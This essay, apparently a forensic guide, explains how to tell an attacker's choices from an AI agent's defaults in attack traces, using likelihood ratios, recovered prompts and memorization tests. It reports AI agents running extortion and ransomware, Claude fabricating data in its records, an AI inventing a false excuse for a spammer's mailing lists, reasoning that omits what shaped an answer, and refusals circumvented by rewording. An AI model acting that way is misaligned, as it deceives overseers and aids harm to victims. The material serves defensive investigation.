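# Telling an operator's choices from a model's defaults in the traces of AI agents

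## Where an artifact can come from, and how to weigh the explanations

Investigators of a cyberattack try to infer who was behind it from traces such as addresses, passwords, file names and turns of phrase. When an AI system wrote those traces, some of them may not reflect any person's decision. The security company Sysdig ran into this problem in July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent encrypted records in an organisation's database and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address for payment. Bitcoin's developer documentation uses that address as the standard example of its format, so it appears widely in language models' training data. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin and has 737 transactions. Clark suggests that either the model reproduced the address from its training data and a stranger owns the wallet, or the attackers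 gave the agent their own wallet, which happens to match the documentation. Sysdig's researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the agent's instructions.

The same doubt applies to any artifact, meaning any specific trace in an agent's output that might identify its source. The operator is the person or group that started the agent and wrote its instructions, not the company that made the model. Judging whether the operator chose an artifact requires understanding how agents produce their output.

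### How an agent's output arises

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the new text is a request to run a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the old text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a closing message without a command.

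The text that goes in is the context. The other ingredient is the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. From the two together the model computes a probability for every possible next token,

P(next token | context, weights),

and the software draws a token according to those probabilities. Because of the draw, the same instructions can yield one user name on Monday and another on Tuesday, and it makes sense to speak of a name that turns up in 30% of runs.

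If the operator's instructions say to create an account called *marta*, the model will almost certainly use that name, so the name in the victim's logs is the operator's choice. When the instructions ask only for an administrator account, the model has to supply a name itself, and its weights determine which names come up often. These frequent names are model defaults, and they tend to fall within a narrow range. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models often answer an ambiguous request as though it had a single meaning, and reduce many valid answers to a stereotyped few.

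The operator writes only part of the context. Codex uses stock base instructions if the user has set none. It then adds a description of file permissions, any instruction files the user keeps, and the working directory and command shell. In Bolin's example, the directory is /Users/mbolin/code/codex5. This path contains Bolin's user name, so an agent that copied it into a script would identify its operator, even though the operator never chose to put the path in the context.

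Tools bring in the rest, such as web pages, file listings, error messages and database rows. Anthropic's engineers also describe agents that write notes for later use, and lead agents that hand tasks to sub-agents, so some of what a model reads is model-written. Outsiders can also plant text in what a model reads.

Because the harness keeps sending the history back to the model, the first appearance of a detail has a different source from the later ones. When an agent first names an account *xadmin*, the name comes from the model's weights. After that, the agent takes the name from its context and repeats it because it has to log in. An investigator should therefore trace an artifact back to its earliest occurrence. A record of the context from late in a long run may not include that occurrence, because the harness replaces an overlong history with a summary.

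### Six possible sources

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, had agents built on 15 different models attack decoy servers and recorded what the agents sent. Their records supply several of the examples below. An artifact can reach the victim by six routes:

- The operator typed it. A wallet address stands in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context), and the agent copies it into a note.
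- The harness added it. Some harnesses fetch web pages with a tool that sends the same User-Agent, the line by which a program identifies itself to a server, whoever the operator is.
- The agent read it during the run, on the target or elsewhere. When a decoy server displayed an example of a valid value, agents sent that value back almost every time.
- It is a memorized string, which the model reproduces from its training data character for character. Decoy servers required agents to name the model they ran on, and agents built on 13 of the 15 models at some point gave the same retired one, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, probably because the name is common in training data.
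- It is a habitual default that copies no single source. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and describe names such as Elara and Elias that recur across models and languages.
- It is a one-off invention. An agent built on the model Kimi-K3 had to write a log entry for a maintenance window and headed it "CHG-4417", a ticket number that the request did not contain.

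Memorized strings, habits and inventions overlap. Habits can also come from the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring combination of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later-stage training data. Unlike a memorized string, a story produced by this habit need not match any one of those 3,053, so a search for the original passage may find nothing even though the name recurs. With no countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average.

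Kimi-K3 may have invented CHG-4417 only once, or it may produce that number whenever a form calls for a ticket. Finding out which is true requires more than one run.

A real identifier also doesn't imply that somebody supplied it. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic. When the output of Llama models degenerated into repetition, it included web addresses of personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Such an address in an attack script would lead an investigator to a real person, but would not by itself be a reason to suspect that person.

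Many artifacts could have come from several sources. The agent in the Sysdig case tried minioadmin:minioadmin, the default login for the storage software MinIO. That login appears in public documentation, surely in many attackers' notes, and almost certainly in the training data of every large model.

Some artifacts come from both an operator and a model. An operator might ask a chatbot for a plausible contact name and paste it into the agent's instructions, so the name appears in the operator's text but came from a model's default. Another operator might read the agent's draft note, see a wallet address that nobody asked for and leave it in, which is a choice even though the operator typed nothing. An operator who writes "do not call the account admin" influences the name but doesn't choose it. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues forbade a list of overused names, the stories concentrated on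 new ones.

The Bitcoin address may be a mixed case of this sort. A commentary, Insurance Journal's *The AI Ransomware That Couldn’t Get Paid* (2026), adds to Sysdig's two explanations the possibility that a person picked the documentation address on purpose, as a placeholder that looks convincing and commits nobody to anything. (The same piece calls the address permanently empty, which is wrong on Sysdig's figures: money has passed through it.)

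For such artifacts, an investigator does better to ask where the characters came from and, separately, whether a person who could have changed them saw them and left them in. The finding can then include both answers, which is more precise than stating only whether the operator chose the artifact.

### Three claims that reports run together

Accounts of agent attacks tend to merge three claims that each need separate evidence: that an AI wrote the trace, that nobody chose a particular detail in it, and that nobody intended the act.

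Evidence of AI authorship comes from the style of the text and the speed of the work. Clark relied partly on heavily annotated throwaway code and on corrections that arrived faster than a person could have written them. This evidence doesn't show who chose the wallet, because an agent that writes an entire script will also copy into it whatever address its instructions contain.

Knowing whether an operator chose a detail is not enough to tell whether they ordered the act. An operator may order an extortion but forget to supply a wallet, so the model fills one in. A security tester may specify every account name and password for an authorised exercise, and the agent may then attack a machine outside the exercise, which nobody told it to do.

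Coverage of the Sysdig case shows how easily these claims get confused. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, introduced it as an attack billed as having "no human directing it". Clark claimed only that an agent carried out the steps. Clark's term for the attacker, "agentic threat actor", still refers to an operator, one whose attack capability comes from an AI agent. According to the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode with Clark as a guest, the discussion covers how Sysdig identified "the direction of a threat actor". The news site Forkast turned an open question into a finding when it reported that, in Sysdig's assessment, the agent "likely hallucinated" the address.

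Sysdig's wording is loose in places. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, a later report on the same attackers, Clark (2026) wrote that JADEPUFFER "chose" the two file types that a tool's help text gives as examples. But help text needs an example, and a model that wrote it would have added one unasked.

*Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates such claims into levels. Whether a fibre came from a certain coat is a source-level question. Whether the wearer of the coat struck the victim is an activity-level question, and whether the blow was a criminal assault is an offence-level question, which the court ultimately decides. The guidance warns that confusing the levels can produce misleading testimony and wrong verdicts. These levels apply only roughly to agents, but they are still useful. "An AI wrote this" is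 a source-level claim, "the operator supplied this address" is an activity-level claim, and "the operator intended to extort" is close to an offence-level claim.

Pasquini and colleagues make a related distinction between who is behind an intrusion, which is the traditional concern of attribution, and which model and harness carried it out. Their methods identify the model and harness, which any number of operators may share. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses the term "agent attribution" for the remaining step of tracing harmful behaviour to the responsible operator, and treats it as something defenders still cannot do.

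### Weighing two explanations

Take an artifact E and two explanations of it: the model supplied it by default (D), or the operator specified it (O). The likelihood ratio compares how probable the artifact is under each:

LR = P(E | D) / P(E | O)

The upright bar reads "given". A ratio above 1 favours the default and a ratio below 1 favours the operator. To arrive at a degree of belief, an investigator also needs the prior odds, which express how the two explanations compared before anyone considered this artifact. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins them:

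posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The numbers in this example are invented. A script creates an account called *svc_nightly*. The model picks that name in 30% of reruns where the instructions leave the name open. Among operators who specify a name for such an account, one in 1,000 would type this one. The name is therefore 0.30 / 0.001 = 300 times as likely if the model supplied it as if the operator specified it. Suppose the rest of the case pointed towards a careful operator who specifies everything, so that the prior odds for a default were 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Multiplying those odds by 300 gives 75 to 1 that the model supplied the name, a probability of nearly 99%.

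The odds that the model supplied the name are the ratio of 300 multiplied by the prior odds. If the prior odds had been 1 to 300, the same artifact would have made the two explanations equally likely. Reading the ratio alone as the odds is an error that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Forensic Science Regulator offers experts a standard paragraph for their reports to guard against it.

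The least reliable figure in the example is the one in 1,000, because reruns can measure how often a model produces a name, but nobody keeps a register of what attackers type. If one operator in 50 would have typed *svc_nightly*, the ratio drops to 15 and the final odds to 3.75 to 1. Digital forensics has little experience with such estimates. Gruber (2025), in *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, noted that the field rarely produces structured estimates of uncertainty and that only niche areas of it use likelihood ratios. Schramp and Gruber (2026) reviewed thirteen works that apply the ratio to traces left by devices and systems. Only two dealt seriously with the relevant population, on which the one-in-1,000 figure depends, and no one had validated any of the thirteen under casework conditions. None of the works covered logs or databases, where much of an agent's activity is recorded.

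The Regulator advises experts to report less precisely when they have less data. With good data, an expert gives a number. With limited data that others can inspect, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". When a probability rests on personal experience alone, the expert gives a verbal statement and says so. The least precise probability determines which form the expert uses, so an investigator who guessed the one in 1,000 should not report the 300, even if many reruns support the 30%.

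A ratio also compares only the explanations put into it, so the list of six sources has to come before the arithmetic. Suppose that in the invented case the victim already had an account called *svc_nightly* on another server, and that an agent that had seen it would reuse the name in 30% of runs. If the prior weights are 4 for the operator, 1 for a default and 1 for copying from the target, multiplying each by its likelihood gives 0.004, 0.3 and 0.3. The default is still 75 times as probable as the operator's choice, but its probability has fallen from nearly 99% to just under 50%.

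Some artifacts yield a ratio near 1. If an agent with no specific guidance tries the default MinIO login nine times in ten, and operators who write out their attack steps include it just as often, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, and the login is no evidence of who chose it. Showing that models reproduce the string doesn't prove it was a default, because that raises only the numerator. Documentation that made the string common in training data also made it familiar to people, which raises the denominator. The Regulator's guidance is that the method may be unable to address the issue when the ratio would be near 1 whatever the examination found.

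Random-looking strings raise a different difficulty. A particular twelve-character password may be extremely improbable from both a model and an operator's password generator. The ratio is then one tiny number divided by another, and neither can be estimated well. The Regulator advises experts who find very low probabilities on both sides to reconsider the explanations they are comparing. An investigator might ask instead whether the password follows a pattern that models tend to produce.

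### Two clues from the same script

It is tempting to multiply. If the user name gives a ratio of 300 and the password beside it gives 100, the product is 30,000. That is right only if, under each explanation, the name has no bearing on the password. The general rule is

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A),

where the last factor asks how probable the second clue is once the first is already there. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the name and password come as a pair from a widely copied tutorial. Whoever uses the name, model or person, goes on to use the password 80% of the time. The last factor is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, the combined ratio stays at 300, and the odds from the earlier example stay at 75 to 1. Careless multiplication would have made them 7,500 to 1. In an intermediate case, where the password follows the name 90% of the time from the model and 30% of the time from operators,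 the second clue is worth a factor of 3.

Agents make the artifacts in a trace more dependent on one another, because each thing they write becomes context for the next. A name that recurs in two hundred commands therefore counts as one observation. Two different defaults from one script also both rely on the assumption that the investigator has rerun the right model. If a different model drove the attack, the measured rates for both defaults may be wrong.

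In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two infant sons after an expert witness multiplied the estimated chance of one cot death by itself to get the chance of two, as though deaths in the same family were unrelated. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and the Law*, the Society wrote to the Lord Chancellor about the miscalculated probability. The courts later quashed the convictions.

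Readers of the Sysdig report could make a milder form of the mistake. The report lists "four independent lines of evidence" that a language model drove the attack. Two of them, the chatty comments and the fast, specific repairs, come from the same stream of scripts, and we would expect both in code that a model writes and corrects in a loop. The fourth, the unresolved Bitcoin address, supports AI authorship only if the model supplied it, which Clark leaves open.

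For larger collections of evidence, forensic statisticians draw Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which events depend on which and attach probabilities to the links. *Follow the trace* (2025), a University of Amsterdam thesis, uses them to assess who did what in cases that combine physical and digital traces. A single script seldom needs a full network. The investigator can start with the artifact that has the highest ratio. For each further artifact, the investigator can then consider only scripts that contain the first one, and estimate how much more often the further artifact would appear under one explanation than under the other.

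## Looking first for the operator's instructions

An investigator should look for a copy of the operator's instructions before testing or comparing anything. The weakest figure in a likelihood ratio is usually the guess about what operators type, and a copy of the instructions makes that guess unnecessary. If the file that started the run tells the agent to call the account *svc_nightly*, the name came from the operator's instructions rather than the model's default, even if the model would have picked the same name in 30% of reruns without that instruction.

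A single line in the instructions is enough to show that the operator supplied a name, but ruling this out requires everything the model read before the name first appeared, because the name could have come from a file, a tool result or an earlier conversation that nobody kept. If the name is missing from a partial record, the operator is less likely to have supplied it but still could have.

Operators edit an agent's instructions between runs, and some agents edit their own, so the investigator has to establish which version the model received in the run under investigation and who wrote the relevant line.

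### Where instructions survive

When a company hosts the model, the harness sends it the context, including the operator's instructions, at every step. The company can also compare customers. Anthropic based one analysis on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But a provider sees only the use of its own models. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, describes an operator who gave up on a model that kept refusing and finished the work with an uncensored one. The account holder may also be another victim rather than the operator. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts and access tokens.

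The fullest records tend to be on the machine where the agent software runs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, on a virtual machine and compared disk images taken before and after each action to see which files changed. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of every session, with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. It also keeps backups of old settings, and when a user deletes a session, it only renames the transcript. But it deletes its logs after 24 hours and never stores the complete context it assembled for the model. An examiner has to rebuild that context from parts, and may miss changes the user made by hand to an instruction file.

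When OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript records the task as a message from the "user", so an investigator who read only that transcript would attribute the model's words to the operator. Gruber and Hilgert explain how to link the two transcripts, and they propose classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The same four labels work for an account name or a wallet address.

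*Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that coding agents read guidance files such as AGENTS.md from the project folder and add them to the prompt, so instructions can also be found there. Users can switch off the visible traces that these agents leave in a project's history, so a history without such traces doesn't mean that no agent worked there. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, also lists intermediate output that the user never sees and the traffic between an AI program and its server as possible sources.

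### When the model runs on the operator's own machine

When an operator downloads a model and runs it locally, no provider has a record of its use, and the traces that survive depend on the software. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, ran ten prompts through each of three popular programs on Windows and Linux, shut the machines down and searched the disks.

LM Studio, a desktop application, kept all ten prompts and all the model's answers, with timestamps. Ollama kept every prompt typed at its command line but none of the answers. With llama.cpp, the most basic of the three, Murtuza could recover prompts included in the launch command, because the command shell keeps a history. The disk held none of the prompts typed in an interactive session, which might have been found only in a copy of the computer's memory taken while the program was running.

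Ollama's perfect score is less useful for investigating agents, because they send requests through a programming interface instead of typing at a command line, and Ollama's history file doesn't record those requests. LM Studio does store them, in a separate set of files, and Ollama's server log may include them if the operator has turned on detailed logging. An investigator who finds an empty Ollama history on a seized machine has therefore learned very little about what an agent received.

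Local use helps the investigator because the model file usually stays on the disk. Ollama's records also include a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file's contents. The hash identifies the exact version of the model, which matters if someone later wants to rerun it.

Each party to an investigation starts with a different part of the record:

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
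| Victim | Commands, scripts and notes that reached its machines; its own network logs | The instructions, unless the malware contains them or the agent software ran on the victim's machine |
| Security firm | Clients' records, samples from public malware collections, files that operators expose by mistake | The provider's logs and the operator's private files |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to its model and what the model returned, for as long as it keeps them | Work done with other models; events that no tool result reported |
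| Police | The operator's disk after a seizure, and provider records if the law lets them demand these | Whatever the operator erased or the software never saved |

Sysdig, a security firm, investigated JADEPUFFER without the operator's prompt, so the question about the Bitcoin address remained unanswered. In an earlier case that also involved ransomware and a famous Bitcoin address, the security firm had the prompt.

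### PromptLock: a famous address in the instructions

In August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found a program they named PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The program contained plain-language requests instead of ready-made attack scripts. It sent these requests to gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, and ran the code that came back. Since the requests were part of the program, anyone with a copy could read them. ESET (2025) noted that the prompt included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator.

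ESET could not tell from the prompt who had written it. CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks* quotes the company's Anton Cherepanov, who knew only that the upload came from the United States. Then a group at New York University got in touch. On 3 September ESET (2025) added to its report that the group's research prototype closely resembled the PromptLock samples. Md Raz, a doctoral student and the lead author of the group's paper, told CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the program during final testing.

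*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works through a series of tasks and ends by writing a ransom note. For that last task, the model receives a prompt, the results of the earlier steps and "a static Bitcoin address (if required)". In the paper's sample note, gpt-oss-20b tells a fictional victim called Jane to pay 1A1zP1eP5QGefi2DMPTfTL5SLmv7DivfNa, the address that received the reward for Bitcoin's first block in 2009. So the researchers put a fixed address into the instructions, and the model copied it. The paper prints only the opening of the note prompt and gives no reason for choosing this address, though a widely recognised placeholder would suit a demonstration that must not collect money.

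An investigator who had only Jane's note would probably have wrongly blamed the model, because the address appears all over the web, a language model could easily reproduce it from memory, and an extortionist who used it would never receive the money. PromptLock is therefore a precedent for the view that JADEPUFFER's operator supplied the documentation address. It is a weak precedent because university researchers have good reason to avoid a working wallet, while criminals have good reason to want one.

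The rest of the paper shows how closely an operator's choices and a model's can mix in code. Raz and colleagues never got the same code twice, even from identical prompts, but the encryption routines were all meant to implement the same cipher because the prompt named it. The researchers also asked for scripts without comments in their standing instructions for coding tasks, so an analyst would have been wrong to attribute the missing comments to a habit of the model.

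The payment demanded in Jane's note is 0.75 bitcoin, valued at about $25,000 "at current rates". That is roughly $33,000 per bitcoin, less than a third of the market price in August 2025. People supplied the payment address, but the outdated exchange rate most likely came from the model's training data.

### What a provider could see

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The operator had put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads when it starts work. Because Claude runs on Anthropic's service, the company's investigators could compare those instructions with what the agent did.

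The operator's file contained a cover story, according to which the work was security testing under official support contracts. It also set out preferred methods and an order of priority for targets. Anthropic's illustration of the file includes a request to communicate in Russian. (The illustrations are simulated, so their wording isn't evidence of the operator's own.)

Claude made many of the other decisions. Anthropic says these included which data to take, how much to demand and how to word the threats. Claude examined stolen financial records to set the ransoms, mostly from $75,000 to $500,000, and filled each note with the victim's own figures and the regulations of its industry. Anthropic's account gives no reason to think the operator knew accounting or American export law, though an analyst who saw only the notes might have inferred knowledge of both.

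The report is less helpful on small artifacts. The notes gave each victim a separate contact email address and a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, but Anthropic does not state whether the operator specified these. It also does not state whether the operator or the model chose the names of the disguised programs. Anthropic could presumably have answered these questions from its logs, but it writes its public reports to warn defenders, and they divide the work by task. An investigator who wants to know who chose a particular address has to ask the provider.

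A second case leaves a similar gap. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations by a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the final selection of data to steal. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, during which it created a new user account, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Unless the instructions specified a name for the account, Claude chose it, and a person may have seen it in the summary and left it unchanged.

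### Conversations that attackers left exposed

Cisco Talos instead used prompt histories that some attackers had accidentally exposed online. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep these histories on the user's own computer. Talos published its analysis in August 2026. It calls the collection "a significant corpus" but gives figures only for individual cases. One operator's files contained 64 sessions. Another's contained two, in which the AI took more than 4,200 actions. A third operator's files contained no conversation, only instruction files, tools and results.

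Many of these operators specified very little. A man who ran a bulk-mail operation gave instructions as short as "u do it" and left the AI to inspect the server, choose a method and check the result. The operator behind the 4,200 actions, a Chinese speaker, supplied a goal, some login details and an occasional hint. The model must therefore have come up with most of the file names, account names and phrases in the output itself, or copied them from what it found while working.

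Other operators did specify details, including some that look exactly like defaults. The operator with the 64 sessions, a speaker of Brazilian Portuguese, was having the AI test logins on a website and told it to "add admin username". Anyone watching from the website's side would have attributed the username to the model or the tool, because *admin* hardly looks like a personal choice.

A Spanish-speaking operator gave an OpenClaw agent a persona called Alex, and the operation's software included an Android app named com.alextelegram.app. Talos could trace the app's name to the persona because it had the configuration files. Without those files, an analyst might have searched for a person called Alex.

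The most detailed instruction file came from an operator whom Talos assesses, with medium confidence, to be a French speaker. The file set how many research agents to launch before coding began and which three output files to produce for each service. A victim or rival firm that found those three output files might well have assumed that the model arranged its work that way by default. The instruction file's headings and agent instructions are in English, and its working notes are in French. Talos attributes the whole file to the operator, but an AI may have drafted the English parts, since people often ask agents to write their own guidance files. In that case, the operator approved the rule about output files but didn't come up with it.

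AI logs on an operator's server don't show that AI produced everything else there. Talos recovered AI conversations from a Turkish speaker who was mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The conversations show the AI repairing services and editing code, but nothing in them connects the AI to the mining tools.

A collection like this could eventually show how often real operators specify a given kind of detail, which investigators now have to guess. Talos has not published such counts. Any count would also overrepresent careless operators, because they are the ones who left their files exposed, and they may be just as careless about specifying names and addresses.

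### The agent's account of itself

Agents explain their work in code comments, progress notes and final reports. A model generates these explanations in the same way as it generates an account name, so they are not enough on their own to show what the operator instructed. A comment such as "using the wallet supplied by the client" may be accurate, or the model may have written it only because such comments usually accompany wallet addresses in code.

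The espionage campaign shows the problem on a large scale. Claude kept written records of the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the passwords didn't work, and some supposedly critical discoveries were public information. Anthropic gives no error rate. The attackers had to check Claude's claims, and an investigator who seizes the records has to check them too.

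Ransom notes are no more reliable. Jane's note says that the attacker has encrypted her files as well as copied them. In Raz and colleagues' experiments, both models always chose to copy files from personal computers and never to encrypt them, so the claim appears to be false. The prompt had asked the model to imagine what an attacker's note might look like, and such notes contain threats of encryption. JADEPUFFER's note also claimed that there was a backup, but there was no evidence of one.

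An agent can also repeat a lie it has been given. The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that the job was defensive testing. If the agent's report then refers to an authorised assessment, that is good evidence of what the instructions contained but no evidence that anyone had authorised the work.

Sometimes the model adds its own explanation. In the bulk-mail case, the AI first objected that the recipients had never signed up to the operator's site. The operator replied that they were former members. The AI accepted this and also suggested that the unrelated company names on the mailing lists were just internal labels for batches of exported data. The operator had not said this, and the lists contradicted it. Someone who read only the AI's last message would have come away with a plausible but false account of where the addresses came from.

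Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, but Gruber and Hilgert caution that agent software can save only what the provider returns. For leading models such as Claude and Gemini, that is a summary of the reasoning, not the original text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, insightful and comprehensive, but they did not test whether the stated reasons determined the output.

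In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and answering exam questions is very different from writing a ransom note, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. But the result means that an agent could copy an address from a web page without mentioning the page in its reasoning. If a trace doesn't show where a detail came from, the investigator can't conclude that the model made it up.

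Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much either. The model generates its answer in a new run, with a different context that may contain nothing about the event except the question.

Stated reasons are still useful as leads if an investigator can check them against something else. OpenClaw gives every tool call an identifier, which appears again with the result and in the program's log. This lets an investigator compare what the agent reported with what the tool returned. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. If the reasoning before a ransom note reads "no address given, using an example", and the investigator can reconstruct the context up to that point and finds no address in it, the case for a default is strong. The same words in a comment in a script recovered from a victim's server add little to what the address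 itself suggests.

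## Testing whether a string was memorized from training data

Often nobody can recover the operator's instructions, and the investigator has only the artifact and a guess at which model produced it. It is tempting to point out that the string is all over the internet and conclude that the model remembered it. That conclusion depends on three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Did the string appear in public text that the model's developer probably used for training? Dated web archives, code repositories and, for a few models, the training data itself can answer this.
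- Can this model produce the string? An extraction test answers this. The investigator prompts the model and checks whether the string comes out.
- Did the model produce it from memory in this attack, without finding it in its context? Only the context answers this directly. Without it, the investigator has to compare probabilities.

Answering "yes" to the first two questions does not answer the third. In the PromptLock case, the model could very likely have written the famous Bitcoin address from memory, but the researchers had supplied it.

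A search can rule out memorization more conclusively than it can confirm it. If the string did not exist until after the developer had finished collecting training data, the model cannot have memorized it, so the string must have come from the context or been newly invented. The search has to cover the time before the incident, because security reports and news coverage spread an attacker's strings across the web within days.

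### Getting a model to repeat its training data

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data, and verbatim extraction counts only exact matches. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it outputs the other 50 (the suffix, about 38 English words). Testers usually make the model pick the most probable token at every step, so each passage has a single yes-or-no result.

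Agents usually draw their tokens at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes or no with a probability. If one attempt produces the string with probability q, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and the chance of at least one hit is

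p = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

In one example, the open research model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The correct next token was its second choice, so the standard test generated a different token and recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix with probability 16.2%, so ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.838^10, or about 83%.

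The formula also shows that repeated attempts can produce a misleading hit. If q is 0.1%, then 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a hit (p is above 99%), but an agent that had one occasion to write the string would have had only a 0.1% chance of doing so. The investigator should therefore report the number of attempts along with the hits, and use q rather than p in a likelihood ratio. Even q applies only to the test prompt, which is seldom the one the attacker's agent received.

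With a downloaded model, the investigator can calculate q without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the string's tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, a string of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5%. Companies that host models often withhold these probabilities, in which case the investigator has to sample.

### What makes a string easier to recall

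Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sometimes reproduced licences, code and other widely copied text. In 2022 they found that a model reproduces more of its training data when it is larger, when the data contains more copies of a passage, and when the prompt includes more of the text that precedes the passage. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat one word forever.

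Later measurements support all three patterns. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on emails from their training data. The standard test extracted 0.76% of the emails from the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% from the one with 2.8 billion and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. Phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data were also easier to extract. Both results make sense because each copy trains the model towards the same continuation, and larger models have more room to store it.

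A longer prompt helps a model recall a memorized string because it narrows down which passage should follow. An agent in the middle of an attack may have a very long context, but it consists of commands and error messages, not the documentation page where the string appeared. A test that prompts the model with that page can therefore greatly overstate how readily the agent would have recalled the string.

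### Memorized books

Research on copyrighted books shows that memorization is uneven. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half when given the first. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

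By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection that contained the books, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given a few opening words, it could write out almost all of the *Harry Potter* novel. Pythia 12B was trained on the same collection but had memorized hardly any of that novel. Neither a text's fame nor a model's average rate of memorization reliably shows whether the model memorized a particular string, so the string has to be tested on that model.

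Cooper and colleagues also ran their procedure on books published after Llama's training data ended. In one of these books, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Such controls make a positive result convincing. An investigator can create a similar control by inventing a dozen strings in the same format as the artifact and testing them with the same prompt. If the model produces the invented strings just as readily, the test is not evidence that it memorized the real one.

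Microsoft's Phi 4, another control, had not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete a few passages from one. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other sources. So extraction can show that a model has stored some words, but not which document it learned them from. A model that recites a login from a storage program's manual may instead have learned it from tutorials that repeat the same login.

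Ahmed and colleagues turned to commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers found wordings that got around the refusal. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, the best runs recovered these shares of the first *Harry Potter* novel:

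| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. None of the four models could continue the opening of a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

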